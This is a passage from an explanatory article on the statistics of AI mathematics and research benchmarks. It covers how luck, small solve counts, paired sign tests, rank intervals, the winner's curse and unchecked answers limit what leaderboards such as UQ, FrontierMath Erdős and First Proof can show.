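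A new run could also solve one of the conjectures that remain unsolved. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of these, two to five at each, and all failed. By the rule of three, its average chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.7%, which would give about one extra solution per pass through the 56. At $300 per attempt the figure would probably be lower, because the 172 attempts generally had larger budgets.

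The score would have been much less stable with a limit of $200. Only four of the six successes on conjecture 74 cost less than that, and only two of the four on conjecture 126. If these shares were Astra's true chances, it would score 2 in about a third of runs, 1 in half, and 0 in a sixth. A score of 0 would tie it with the four models it beat. This assumes Astra would have worked the same way with less money, which is doubtful, since it had access to its remaining budget.

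At the success rates in the table, a run with the larger budgets would solve two conjectures 22% of the time, three 44% of the time, four 28% of the time and all five 6% of the time. The same model could therefore score anywhere from 2.9% to 7.4%. These percentages are rough because the attempts had different budgets and some failed attempts might have succeeded with more money.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the attempts

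Repeating the attempts and averaging the results reduces the luck in the attempts, but not the luck in which questions are on the list.

Suppose a model has its own chance *p* of solving each question. Let *B* be the variance of *p* from one question to the next, a measure of how unequal the questions are for that model. Let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how unpredictable single attempts are. If the model makes *k* attempts at each of *n* independent questions, the variance of its average score is

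( *B* + *W*/*k* ) / *n*

and the standard error is the square root of this. More attempts shrink only *W*, while more questions shrink both terms. With a single attempt per question, *B* + *W* equals *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the true solve rate. The intervals above therefore already cover both kinds of luck, and there is no need to widen them for variation between attempts.

Astra's larger-budget results show how little repetition can help when most questions are far too hard. If its observed success rates are the true ones, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points with one attempt per conjecture. Four attempts per conjecture would reduce it to 2.3 points, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 2.2. Using the same effort as those four attempts per conjecture to try four times as many similar conjectures (272) once each would reduce it to 1.3. At the $300 limit, Astra either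 always or never solved a given conjecture, so *W* appears to be close to zero and repetition would achieve almost nothing.

For someone who cares only about these 68 conjectures, *B* drops out of the calculation, and the standard error is about 1.2 points with one attempt and 0.6 with four. Repeated attempts are well worth running to measure how a model performs on a fixed list, but they are a poor way to estimate how it would do on new questions.

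A model can also get the same score in two runs while solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers an older benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's own test software. It solved four problems in both runs and a different two in each, so the outcome changed on four problems. Some of the difference may be due to the software.

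Across the two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems (17%) at least once. This figure measures something different from the average score and should not replace it, because the number of problems solved at least once tends to rise with the number of attempts. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. For the same reason, Astra's five solved conjectures are not comparable with the zeros of four models that had only one attempt at each conjecture.

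## When one model can be said to rank above another

On UQ, o3-pro has four verified solutions and Claude Opus 4 has none. The confidence intervals for their true rates overlap, but that doesn't settle whether o3-pro is better, because the difference between two scores can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. Both models attempted the same 500 questions, which allows a paired comparison that counts only the questions one model solved and the other did not.

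### Why it takes six solutions to beat none

Claude Opus 4 and o3-pro had different results on four questions, and o3-pro did better on all four. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of all four favouring the same model would be 0.125. This is the two-sided p-value from the exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test when the data are pairs of successes and failures.

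In general, if *d* questions split two models and the less successful one won *c* of them, the p-value is

*p* = 2 × Σ C(*d*, *k*) / 2ᵈ, adding up the terms from *k* = 0 to *k* = *c*

The p-value is capped at 1. When the weaker model has no wins, it is 2/2ᵈ, where d is the number of wins for the stronger model, so it halves with each extra win. Three wins to none give 0.25, four give 0.125, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031. Six is the first result below 0.05, so a model with fewer than six verified solutions can't be separated from a model with none at the usual 5% level.

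The p-value does not depend on how many questions the models attempted, because a question that both models fail is no evidence that either is better. If one model solves four questions and the other solves none, the p-value is 0.125 whether they attempted 50 questions or 50,000.

No pair of models on UQ passes this test. The p-value for o3-pro's four solutions against Gemini 2.5 Pro's three is 1, the highest possible. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions against none give a p-value of 0.5.

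### Less strict versions of the test

The threshold of six depends on the version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several, including two that are more lenient than the exact test. The mid-p version gives the observed result itself only half its usual weight. The asymptotic version uses a bell curve instead of exact probabilities. It divides the difference between the two models' wins by the square root of their combined wins, and a quotient of at least 1.96 is significant.

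The table shows how many of the split questions the stronger model has to win for a significant result.

| Wins for the weaker model | Exact test | Mid-p test | Asymptotic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

An example from Fagerland and colleagues falls between the thresholds. Doctors tested 21 children for over-sensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. The result changed for eight, seven for the worse and one for the better. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, and the mid-p test gives 0.039.

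Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test because it misses too many real differences. They calculated each version's false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test averaged 2.0%, well below the permitted 5%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The asymptotic test averaged 4.3% and reached 5.4% at worst.

By the asymptotic test, o3-pro's lead over Claude Opus 4 would be significant (p = 0.046). But the test's false-alarm rate looks acceptable partly because it averages in many cases where too few questions split the models for any result to be significant. If exactly four questions split two equally good models, the chance of a false alarm is one in eight. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares computer programs that label research papers, uses the bell-curve approximation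 only when at least 20 items split two programs. On UQ, no more than seven questions split any pair of models.

Readers of a leaderboard can make many comparisons at once, which is a good reason to keep the stricter threshold of six. Someone who planned from the start to compare only two models could reasonably use the mid-p test and accept a threshold of five.

### How many questions it would take

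If o3-pro's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rates were equal to their scores on UQ, 0.8% and 0.6%, o3-pro would be a third better. A standard formula gives the number of questions each model would have to attempt for an 80% chance of a significant result:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂) ) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the true rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success. The answer is about 27,000 questions, 55 times as many as UQ has. The models would solve about 218 and 164 of them.

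For true rates of 40% and 30%, which have the same ratio, about 350 questions would be enough, because there would be more questions that only one of the models solves. If the models' successes are unrelated, a list of 500 questions would contain about 230 such questions at these higher rates, but only about seven at the lower rates.

A new set of 500 questions could reverse the order. If the models' true rates were 0.8% and 0.6%, the better model would finish ahead about 57% of the time, finish behind about 28% of the time, and tie about 14% of the time.

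Fewer questions would be needed if the models tended to solve the same ones. In the best case, the better model would solve every question the other did and a few more, and about 4,000 questions would be enough. But so far only one of UQ's ten solved questions has verified solutions from two models, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, call parts of a benchmark non-informative if they don't distinguish between models. They found that 15 models were almost equivalent on the virology questions in MMLU, and they suggest leaving such subjects out of a ranking, provided that separate data are used to choose which ones to drop. On UQ, 490 of the 500 questions currently have no verified solution from any model. Leaving them out would not change the results of the sign test, because it already excludes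 them.

### When a best guess is enough

People choosing a model today can't wait for 27,000 questions, and may reasonably object that a best guess doesn't need a significance test. They need to know which model is more likely to be better, and a p-value doesn't give that probability.

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the higher-scoring model also has the higher true rate. If every true rate is equally likely at the start and the two models' results are independent, that probability is about 64% after scores of four and three out of 500, and about 97% after scores of four and zero.

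A 97% probability that the leader is better is consistent with a p-value of 0.125, and both come from the same coin tosses. The p-value counts a four-to-none result in either direction, which doubles it from 0.0625. When solve rates are this low, the Bayesian probability that the leader is not better is almost exactly half the mid-p value. For four to none, the mid-p value is 0.0625, so that probability is about 3%.

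The test measures how surprising the result would be if the models were equally good, whereas the Bayesian calculation starts by assuming that they almost certainly differ, possibly by a lot. Someone who expects leading models to be similar would need a different starting assumption. If true rates typically differ from their shared average by about a third of that average, the probability that the leader is better falls from 97% to 80% for four against zero, and from 64% to 58% for four against three.

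A model is also less likely to be the best of all than to be better than one particular model. Under the original assumption, the chance that o3-pro has the highest true rate of the eight models in UQ's published results is only about 50%.

Weak evidence that one model is better is enough to act on when the models cost the same and a wrong choice does little harm. A researcher with one unsolved question and access to both o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro might as well try o3-pro first. The expected benefit is only about one extra solution per 500 questions, so a difference in price could easily outweigh it. If o3-pro cost twice as much per attempt, the money for 500 o3-pro attempts would pay for 1,000 Gemini attempts, which at the observed rates would produce six solutions instead of four. Claiming that o3-pro is the better model requires stronger evidence, because at a 64% probability the claim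 has more than a one in three chance of being wrong.

### From pairs of models to rank intervals

A leaderboard with eight models involves 28 pairs, and some pairs are likely to look different by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, combine the pairwise tests into a rank interval for each model, meaning the range of positions it could plausibly hold. The method works as follows:

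1. Test the model against each of the others, once for whether it is better and once for whether it is worse.
2. Make the tests stricter to allow for their number. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's procedure. With seven rivals, the smallest p-value has to be below a seventh of the permitted error rate, the next below a sixth, and so on until one fails.
3. Count the models that are significantly better. The best position the model could hold is one place below them.
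4. Count the models that are significantly worse. The worst position it could hold is one place above them.

If no test is significant, a model's rank interval covers the whole leaderboard. The exact sign test gives this result for all eight models on UQ, so each could rank anywhere from first to eighth. Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the threshold from six solutions to nine. This is the number o3-pro would need to be ranked above a model with none, given seven rivals and an error rate of 2.5% in each direction.

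Neuhof and Benjamini use a paired t-test, which suits average scores over many questions. On UQ, the t-test would have the same weakness as the asymptotic test. Before any correction, it gives a p-value of 0.045 when one model has four solutions and the other has none.

### Why ordinary resampling fails when models tie

The bootstrap seems to be a simpler way to get rank intervals. We would rank the models on thousands of redrawn lists of 500 questions, allowing repeats within each list. A model's rank interval would be the middle 95% of its positions.

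Bootstrap intervals for ranks work badly when models are truly tied. Neuhof and Benjamini tested them on simulated leaderboards where they knew the true ranks. They counted a tied model's interval as correct only if it included every position the tied group occupied. The intervals were meant to be correct 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the setting. When there were ties, bootstrap intervals were correct only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Without ties, the figures were 98% for the bootstrap and almost 100% for pairwise tests. The simulated scores followed bell curves, so the exact percentages may not apply to a leaderboard with a handful of solutions.

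The bootstrap fails because it treats a gap that arose by luck as if it were real. If two equally good models happen to score four and one, their redrawn scores will also cluster around four and one. A score of zero is the extreme case, because it stays at zero in every redraw. Claude Opus 4 scored zero, so it could never finish ahead of another model. It would finish behind o3-pro, which has four solutions, in 98% of redraws, and behind DeepSeek-R1, which has only one, in 63%.

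One remedy is to draw fewer questions in each bootstrap sample than the list contains. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that, in large samples, this correctly estimates the spread of ranks even when models are tied. Smaller samples are noisier, so the noise outweighs small accidental gaps between tied models and they swap ranks easily.

### The winner's curse

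The top-ranked model's score tends to overstate its ability, because the model usually ranks first partly by luck. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two simulated models whose true success rates are 50% and 50.5%. On a test of 500 tasks, the worse model comes first 43% of the time. The winning score averages 51.5%, but the winner's true success rate averages 50.3%.

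The effect can be proportionally much larger when solutions are rare. Suppose all eight models on UQ had the same true solve rate, equal to their average score of 0.275%. Each would solve 1.4 questions on average, but the top model would average 3.2 and would solve four or more about a third of the time. UQ's top count of four would therefore be unremarkable even if no model were better than another. Few people would believe that GPT-4o is as good as o3-pro, but the evidence against it comes from sources other than UQ's solve counts.

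Xu and colleagues use small redraws to estimate how much luck has inflated the score at each position:

1. Draw *m* tasks at random from the *N* on the benchmark, allowing repeats. They set *m* to *N* to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Every model keeps its own results on the tasks drawn.
2. Rank the models on the redrawn tasks.
3. Take the model that comes first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the redraw. The difference is the luck that helped it come first in the redraw.
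4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because a smaller set of tasks leaves more room for luck than the full benchmark does.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

The same procedure corrects second place, third place and so on. The redraws also give each model a probability of holding each position, and Xu and colleagues use the middle 80% of a model's positions as its rank interval. They then group the models into tiers, starting at the top of the board. A model joins the current tier if at least one position lies in its interval and in the interval of every model already in the tier. Otherwise it starts a new tier.

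### What the correction does to a large leaderboard

Xu and colleagues applied this method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software problems. Two of the 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

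The order at the top was also uncertain. The joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-placed system did so in 26.4%. Both leaders had rank intervals from first to sixth, and the top tier contained 13 systems.

The size of a tier depends heavily on the method's settings. With 95% intervals instead of 80%, the top tier grew from 13 systems to 24. Many of the tasks come from the same software projects, and when Xu and colleagues allowed results within a project to rise and fall together, the tier shrank to four. They note that their intervals summarise the redraws and do not guarantee coverage for all models at once.

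Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and on 12 of them, more than one model was in the top tier. The largest correction was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation of the top score requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and used the other half to measure how good the winner was. The winner's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. They also ran simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true rates. The average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in any one simulation fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method therefore removes most of the bias, but it can't measure how lucky a particular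 winner was. It can also overcorrect when the leader is well ahead.

### Whether the method suits a handful of solutions

These results are good evidence for benchmarks on which models solve a large share of the tasks. The lowest winning score among the 14 was 36%, and Xu and colleagues chose the size of the redraws using simulations centred on solve rates of 50% and 75%. Their proof relies on the central limit theorem, which gives a poor approximation when a model has only four successes.

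On UQ, the answer would depend largely on the size of the redraws. With the default of 268 questions, o3-pro would keep at least one solution, and so finish ahead of Claude Opus 4, in 88% of redraws, and the two would tie in the rest. That makes o3-pro's lead look fairly secure, although it is unconvincing by the exact sign test. Xu and colleagues also tried much smaller redraws, down to 12 tasks for a benchmark of 500. At that size, o3-pro would have no solutions in 91% of redraws, and most of the board would usually be tied at zero. No redraw of any size could put Claude Opus 4 ahead. For boards as sparse as UQ's, rank intervals from exact sign tests are safer.

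### A benchmark with enough solutions to rank models

The models in *OEIS Open* solved enough conjectures for some differences to be clear. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%.

Even if the models' successes were unrelated, the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash would have a p-value below 0.01. The gaps between GPT-5.5 and each of the other two models are smaller, and their p-values would be about 0.15. The rank intervals would then be first to second for Claude Opus 4.8, first to third for GPT-5.5 and second to third for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

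A paired comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which counts only the conjectures that exactly one of them solved, might settle more. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 19 more conjectures than GPT-5.5. If their successes were unrelated, about 200 conjectures would have been solved by only one of the two, and a lead of 19 would not be significant. It would be significant if that number were about 80 or fewer. There is some evidence that models tend to solve the same conjectures. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of the 100 conjectures in OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of the benchmark, with a limit of $200 each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 35 of those 44 with a quarter of the budget, when about 13 would be expected if their successes were unrelated.

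A high solve rate doesn't help rank two models that are almost equal. On the same 100 conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43, one fewer than Claude Fable 5. A lead of one gives a p-value of 1 in the exact sign test, no matter how many conjectures were solved by only one of the models. If the true rates were 43% and 44% and the models' successes were unrelated, it would take about 39,000 conjectures to tell them apart. The benchmark's conjectures came from a collection of 2,649.

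## Answers that nobody has checked

A solve count is reliable only if somebody has checked every answer. In FrontierMath Erdős, Lean accepts or rejects every proof, so Adamczewski and Bloom could report a result for all 68 conjectures. In UQ, the eight original models produced 193 answers that passed the validator, but by September 2025 reviewers had settled only 106 of them, leaving 87 open. Under this partial verification, a model's solve count depends on how many of its answers reviewers have checked as well as on how many were right.

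### Why a verdict can be missing

Statisticians treat unchecked answers as missing data. Their usual classification goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, *Inference and Missing Data*, and it turns on the reason for the gap. Suppose reviewers have time for only half of a model's answers:

- They might toss a coin for each answer. The verdicts are then missing completely at random, and the share of right answers among the checked ones is a fair estimate for all of them.
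- They might check more physics answers than mathematics answers, but choose without regard to quality within each subject. Since the subject of every answer is on record, they can estimate each subject separately and combine the results. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the choice is not random overall.
- They might find it easier to reach a verdict on a wrong answer than on a right one. The verdicts are then "missing not at random", and no calculation from the checked answers alone can remove the distortion, because its size depends on the answers that nobody has checked.

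Researchers could record some of the reasons that answers in UQ went unchecked. Nie and colleagues thank 24 people for helping to verify answers to questions those people had asked, so whether an answer was checked depended partly on whether the asker was still reachable and willing to help. It also depended on whether the answer was correct, because wrong answers are easier to settle. A reviewer can reject a proof after finding one invented citation or false step, but has to follow every line to accept it.

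### Five treatments, two leaders

o3-pro has four verified solutions from 46 checked answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has three from ten. Which model comes first depends on what we assume about the 29 and 15 passing answers that reviewers left open.

| Assumption about the unchecked answers | o3-pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are wrong | 4 | 3 | o3-pro |
| Ignore them and use the share of checked answers that are right | 9% | 30% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
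| They are right as often as the checked ones | 6.5 | 7.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Reviewers were twice as likely to settle a wrong answer as a right one | 12.0 | 11.5 | o3-pro |
| All are right | 33 | 18 | o3-pro |

UQ's leaderboard uses the first assumption. It penalises the model with the larger share of unchecked answers, which here is Gemini.

Gemini's lead in the second row could easily be luck. Of the two models' 56 checked answers, seven are right. If those seven were scattered at random, three or more would fall among Gemini's ten checked answers about 10% of the time. That is also the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two shares. The p-value accounts only for chance, not for reviewers' tendency to settle wrong answers first.

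The fourth row does allow for that tendency. Suppose a model has *N* passing answers, of which reviewers have found *s* right and *f* wrong, and suppose a wrong answer was *k* times as likely as a right one to get a verdict. If *c* is the chance that a right answer got one, the model has about *s*/*c* right answers and *f*/(*kc*) wrong ones. These must add up to *N*, so

estimated right answers = *N* × *s* / ( *s* + *f*/*k* )

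The formula gives the third row when *k* = 1 and the fourth when *k* = 2. Nobody knows *k*, and a modest change in it can reverse the order of the models, which switches at *k* = 1.75, even when *k* is the same for both. The totals also depend heavily on *k*. Of the 144 questions with a passing answer, the formula gives the number with a correct one as about 16 if *k* is 1, 29 if *k* is 2 and 48 if *k* is 4. Reviewers have confirmed ten.

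### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers with missing data should first work out what they can conclude without assuming anything about the missing values. For a solve count, they can count every unchecked answer as wrong to get the lowest possible value, and as right to get the highest.

| Model | Verified | Passed the validator but unchecked | Possible right answers among those that passed | Possible right answers among all 500 |
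|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 4 | 29 | 4 to 33 | 4 to 458 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 15 | 3 to 18 | 3 to 493 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 11 | 2 to 13 | 2 to 488 |
| o3 | 1 | 19 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 476 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 6 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 496 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 497 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 497 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 500 |

These ranges show what a complete check of these particular answers could find. They are not confidence intervals, because they don't account for chance in the choice of questions or in the models' attempts.

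One model is certain to rank above another only if its lowest possible score exceeds the other's highest. Counting only answers that passed the validator, this is true of six of the 28 pairs. o3-pro beats Claude Sonnet 3.7, and each of the five models with a verified solution beats GPT-4o. o3-pro at least ties with Claude Opus 4. The top five could be in any order, and o3, now fourth, could have more right answers than have been verified for any model.

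Even the six certain orderings depend on the assumption that every answer the validator rejected is wrong. In a test on questions with known answers, however, it rejected about two thirds of the right ones. If GPT-4o had three right answers, a validator with that record would reject all three 28% of the time. The last column of the table drops the assumption, and none of the orderings is certain any more, because every model's lowest possible value is at most four and its highest is at least 458.

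A small experiment by Nie and colleagues gives a more realistic upper limit than 458 for the number of questions o3-pro solved. Human reviewers judged four models' answers to 25 UQ questions. The validator had passed three of the 100 answers, and the reviewers accepted one of those three and none of the 97 it had rejected. By the rule of three, as many as 3% of rejected answers could still be right. o3-pro was not in this experiment, but a rate of 3% among its 425 rejected answers would mean 13 more solutions, three times its verified count. The real limit is higher, because the 97 answers address only 25 questions.

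### What GPT-5's zero means

UQ lists 88 passing answers and no verified solutions for GPT-5, without the number reviewed, so the worst-case range is 0 to 88.

When reviewers checked other models' answers, they found a right answer to about 11% of the questions. If GPT-5's 88 passing answers were right equally often, about ten would be right, and the chance that all 88 were wrong would be less than one in 10,000. Reviewers would have to reject about 26 in a row before GPT-5's solve count of zero became good evidence that it is right less often than that. No original model's solve count rose between September 2025 and June 2026 either, although dozens of their answers were waiting for review. A shortage of reviewers explains GPT-5's zero and the unchanged counts more simply than a long run of rejections does.

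GPT-5's sixth place isn't meaningful for now, because the ranking counts unchecked answers as wrong. GPT-5 would need five right answers, about 6% of those that passed, to overtake o3-pro's current count. That doesn't show it is the best model on the board, since o3-pro's own unchecked answers could raise the target.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest remedy is to let chance decide which answers experts check. If they draw *m* of a model's *N* unchecked answers at random and find *x* right, the estimate for the model's total is

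verified solutions + *N* × *x*/*m*

Suppose experts checked ten of o3-pro's 29 open answers and found one right. The estimate would be 4 + 2.9, or about seven right answers. The experts must reach a verdict on all ten, however long it takes, because giving up on the difficult ones would again bias the sample towards wrong answers.

Random sampling removes the bias, but small samples contain little information about rare events. If all ten sampled answers were wrong, as many as six of the 29 could still be right (at the usual 5% level), so the audit would not settle whether o3-pro is ahead of Gemini.

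The difficulty is worse for rejected answers. Suppose four of o3-pro's 425 rejected answers are right. If experts checked 50 at random, they would miss all four about 60% of the time. The formula would add 8.5 solutions to the total if they found one and 17 if they found two. The estimate is right on average, but no single sample can give a value close to the true four.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

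Experts need not give every answer the same chance. They can check promising answers more often and correct for it afterwards, using a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Each right answer counts as one divided by its chance of getting a check. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *π* is that chance, the estimated total is

Σ *y*/*π*, adding up over the checked answers

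Suppose a model gives 20 short answers and 40 long ones. Experts check 16 of the short answers and find two right, then check four of the long ones and find one right. Each right short answer had an 80% chance of being checked, so it counts as 1.25. The right long answer had a 10% chance, so it counts as ten, representing itself and nine long answers that nobody checked. The model therefore gets an estimated 12.5 right answers, compared with three confirmed.

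Ten of those 12.5 come from a single proof. If that proof had contained an error, the estimate would have been 2.5. Such jumps average out when there are many right answers, but they dominate the result when there are only a handful, so one verdict could completely change a ranking based on the weighted totals.

The method also requires every answer to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. UQ sends only passing answers to reviewers, so its rejected answers have no chance of being checked, and no weight can represent them. For passing answers, a researcher could estimate the chance from the subject, the length of the answer or the date of the question. Those estimates would correct for gaps in checking caused by recorded factors, but not for reviewers' tendency to settle wrong answers first.

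### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

AI judges can give a verdict on every answer, but treating those verdicts as true carries their errors into the score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to use both kinds of verdict. The AI judge scores everything, human experts check a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate in a form that applies directly to a solve rate:

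(*λ*/*U*) × Σ *g* + (1/*L*) × Σ ( *z* − *λg* )

The first sum covers the *U* answers that only the AI judge has checked, and the second covers the *L* answers that humans have also checked. The judge's verdict is *g* and the human verdict is *z*, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The number *λ* sets the weight of the AI verdicts.

Suppose a model has given 500 answers and experts check 50 at random. The judge accepts seven of the 50, but the experts confirm two. Among the other 450, the judge accepts 60. With *λ* = 1, the first part is 60/450, or 13.3%, and the correction is (2 − 7)/50, or −10%, so the estimated solve rate is 3.3%. Using the judge alone would give 13.4%, and using the experts' sample alone would give 4%.

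For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is correct on average, even if the judge is biased. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only fail to make the estimate more precise, as long as they come from a source independent of the data being analyzed. An AI judge tuned on the same 50 expert verdicts would break this condition. The choice of *λ* also matters, because a judge that accepts many wrong answers can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) sets *λ* from the data and reports that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one that uses only human verdicts.

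How much the AI verdicts help depends on how closely they track the human ones. With the best *λ*, the variance of the estimate is

( Var(*z*)/*L* ) × ( 1 − *ρ*² × *U*/(*U* + *L*) )

where *ρ* is the correlation between human and AI verdicts. When right answers are very rare, *ρ*² is roughly the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) times its recall (the share of right answers that it accepts). For UQ's validator, the 11% of checked questions with a right answer and a recall of 34% from the test with known answers give about 4%. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, 100 expert verdicts would then be worth only about 104. A judge with 80% precision and 80% recall would make the same 100 worth nearly 280.

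When right answers are rare, the experts' sample may contain none. The formula with *λ* = 1 then subtracts the judge's acceptance rate in the sample from its acceptance rate elsewhere, so the estimated solve rate can be negative. Error bars based on a bell curve are no more reliable here than they were for raw scores.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human verdicts a study needs. Treating AI verdicts as human ones makes that number look smaller than it is. When the AI verdicts are uninformative, the formulas reduce to the classical sample-size formulas, and they would nearly do so for UQ's validator.

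### Unjudged documents in search research

Researchers who compare search systems have faced unchecked answers since the 1990s. At TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, systems search collections of hundreds of thousands of documents, too many for people to judge for every query. The organisers pool each participating system's top results, often the first 100, and have people judge only those. The standard scores count every document outside the pool as irrelevant, much as UQ counts an unchecked answer as wrong.

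Justin Zobel tested whether this was fair in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998). A system that contributes to the pool has an advantage, because people judge the documents that it alone found. For each system, Zobel removed the relevant documents that no other system had contributed and scored the system again as if it had not contributed to the pool. In one year's data, including these documents raised a system's score by only 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Zobel concluded that the pools had missed many relevant documents but that the comparisons between systems were reliable.

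In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (2004), Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees examined much larger gaps. They took well-judged TREC collections, discarded increasingly large random portions of the judgments, and compared the resulting system rankings with the original ones. Rankings by the standard measures moved further from the originals as more judgments were removed. Rankings by a new measure, bpref, changed less because it ignores unjudged documents and counts how often a system places a document judged irrelevant above one judged relevant. Bpref becomes coarse when a query has only one or two relevant documents, so they added a variant for such cases.

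These results are less reassuring for UQ than they might seem. TREC averages scores over dozens of queries, many with numerous relevant documents, so missing one document has little effect. Buckley and Voorhees discarded judgments at random, whereas in UQ, whether an answer has been judged depends on whether it is right. A TREC judgment also applies to every system that returns the same document, so later systems benefit from earlier judgments, but somebody has to read each new model's proof. This is why GPT-5 could have 88 passing answers and no credit when it was added.

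UQ could borrow one practice from TREC, whose pools take the same number of top results from each contributing system. UQ's reviewers could reach a verdict on the same share of each model's answers before solve counts are compared.

### First Proof referees every answer

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, keeps its list of problems short so that every answer gets a verdict. The contributors have already solved the problems, so referees know that an answer exists and can compare a model's proof with a human one.

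First Proof's first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Anyone could try the problems, and mathematicians discussed the results online. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They gave four AI systems 24 hours for ten new problems, with no human help. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard for two days and refereed 39 answers under animal code names. Each answer had two or three referees. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees who found a mathematical gap had to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review. If not, the answer needed major revisions and failed.

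| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's row adds up to nine because errors in OpenAI's interface left it without an answer to problem 6. Those errors were unrelated to the quality of its mathematics, so this gap is much less serious than UQ's. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have produced a flawless proof, since it relies mainly on the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and did at least as well on every other problem.

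The missing answer still affects what the results can show. ProofCouncil passed five problems that Momus failed, and Momus passed none that ProofCouncil failed, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.063. A sixth win for ProofCouncil, on problem 6, would have lowered it to 0.031. Even with every submitted answer refereed, no pair of systems differs significantly.

Published accounts of the scores also differ. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) placed UCLA second and OpenAI third, although the two systems passed the same five problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave ProofCouncil six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four to five, because some answers were borderline. First Proof (2026) later announced that ProofCouncil had scored nine in the next batch, two more than before, which implies seven in this one. The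 extra point may be credit for problem 6.

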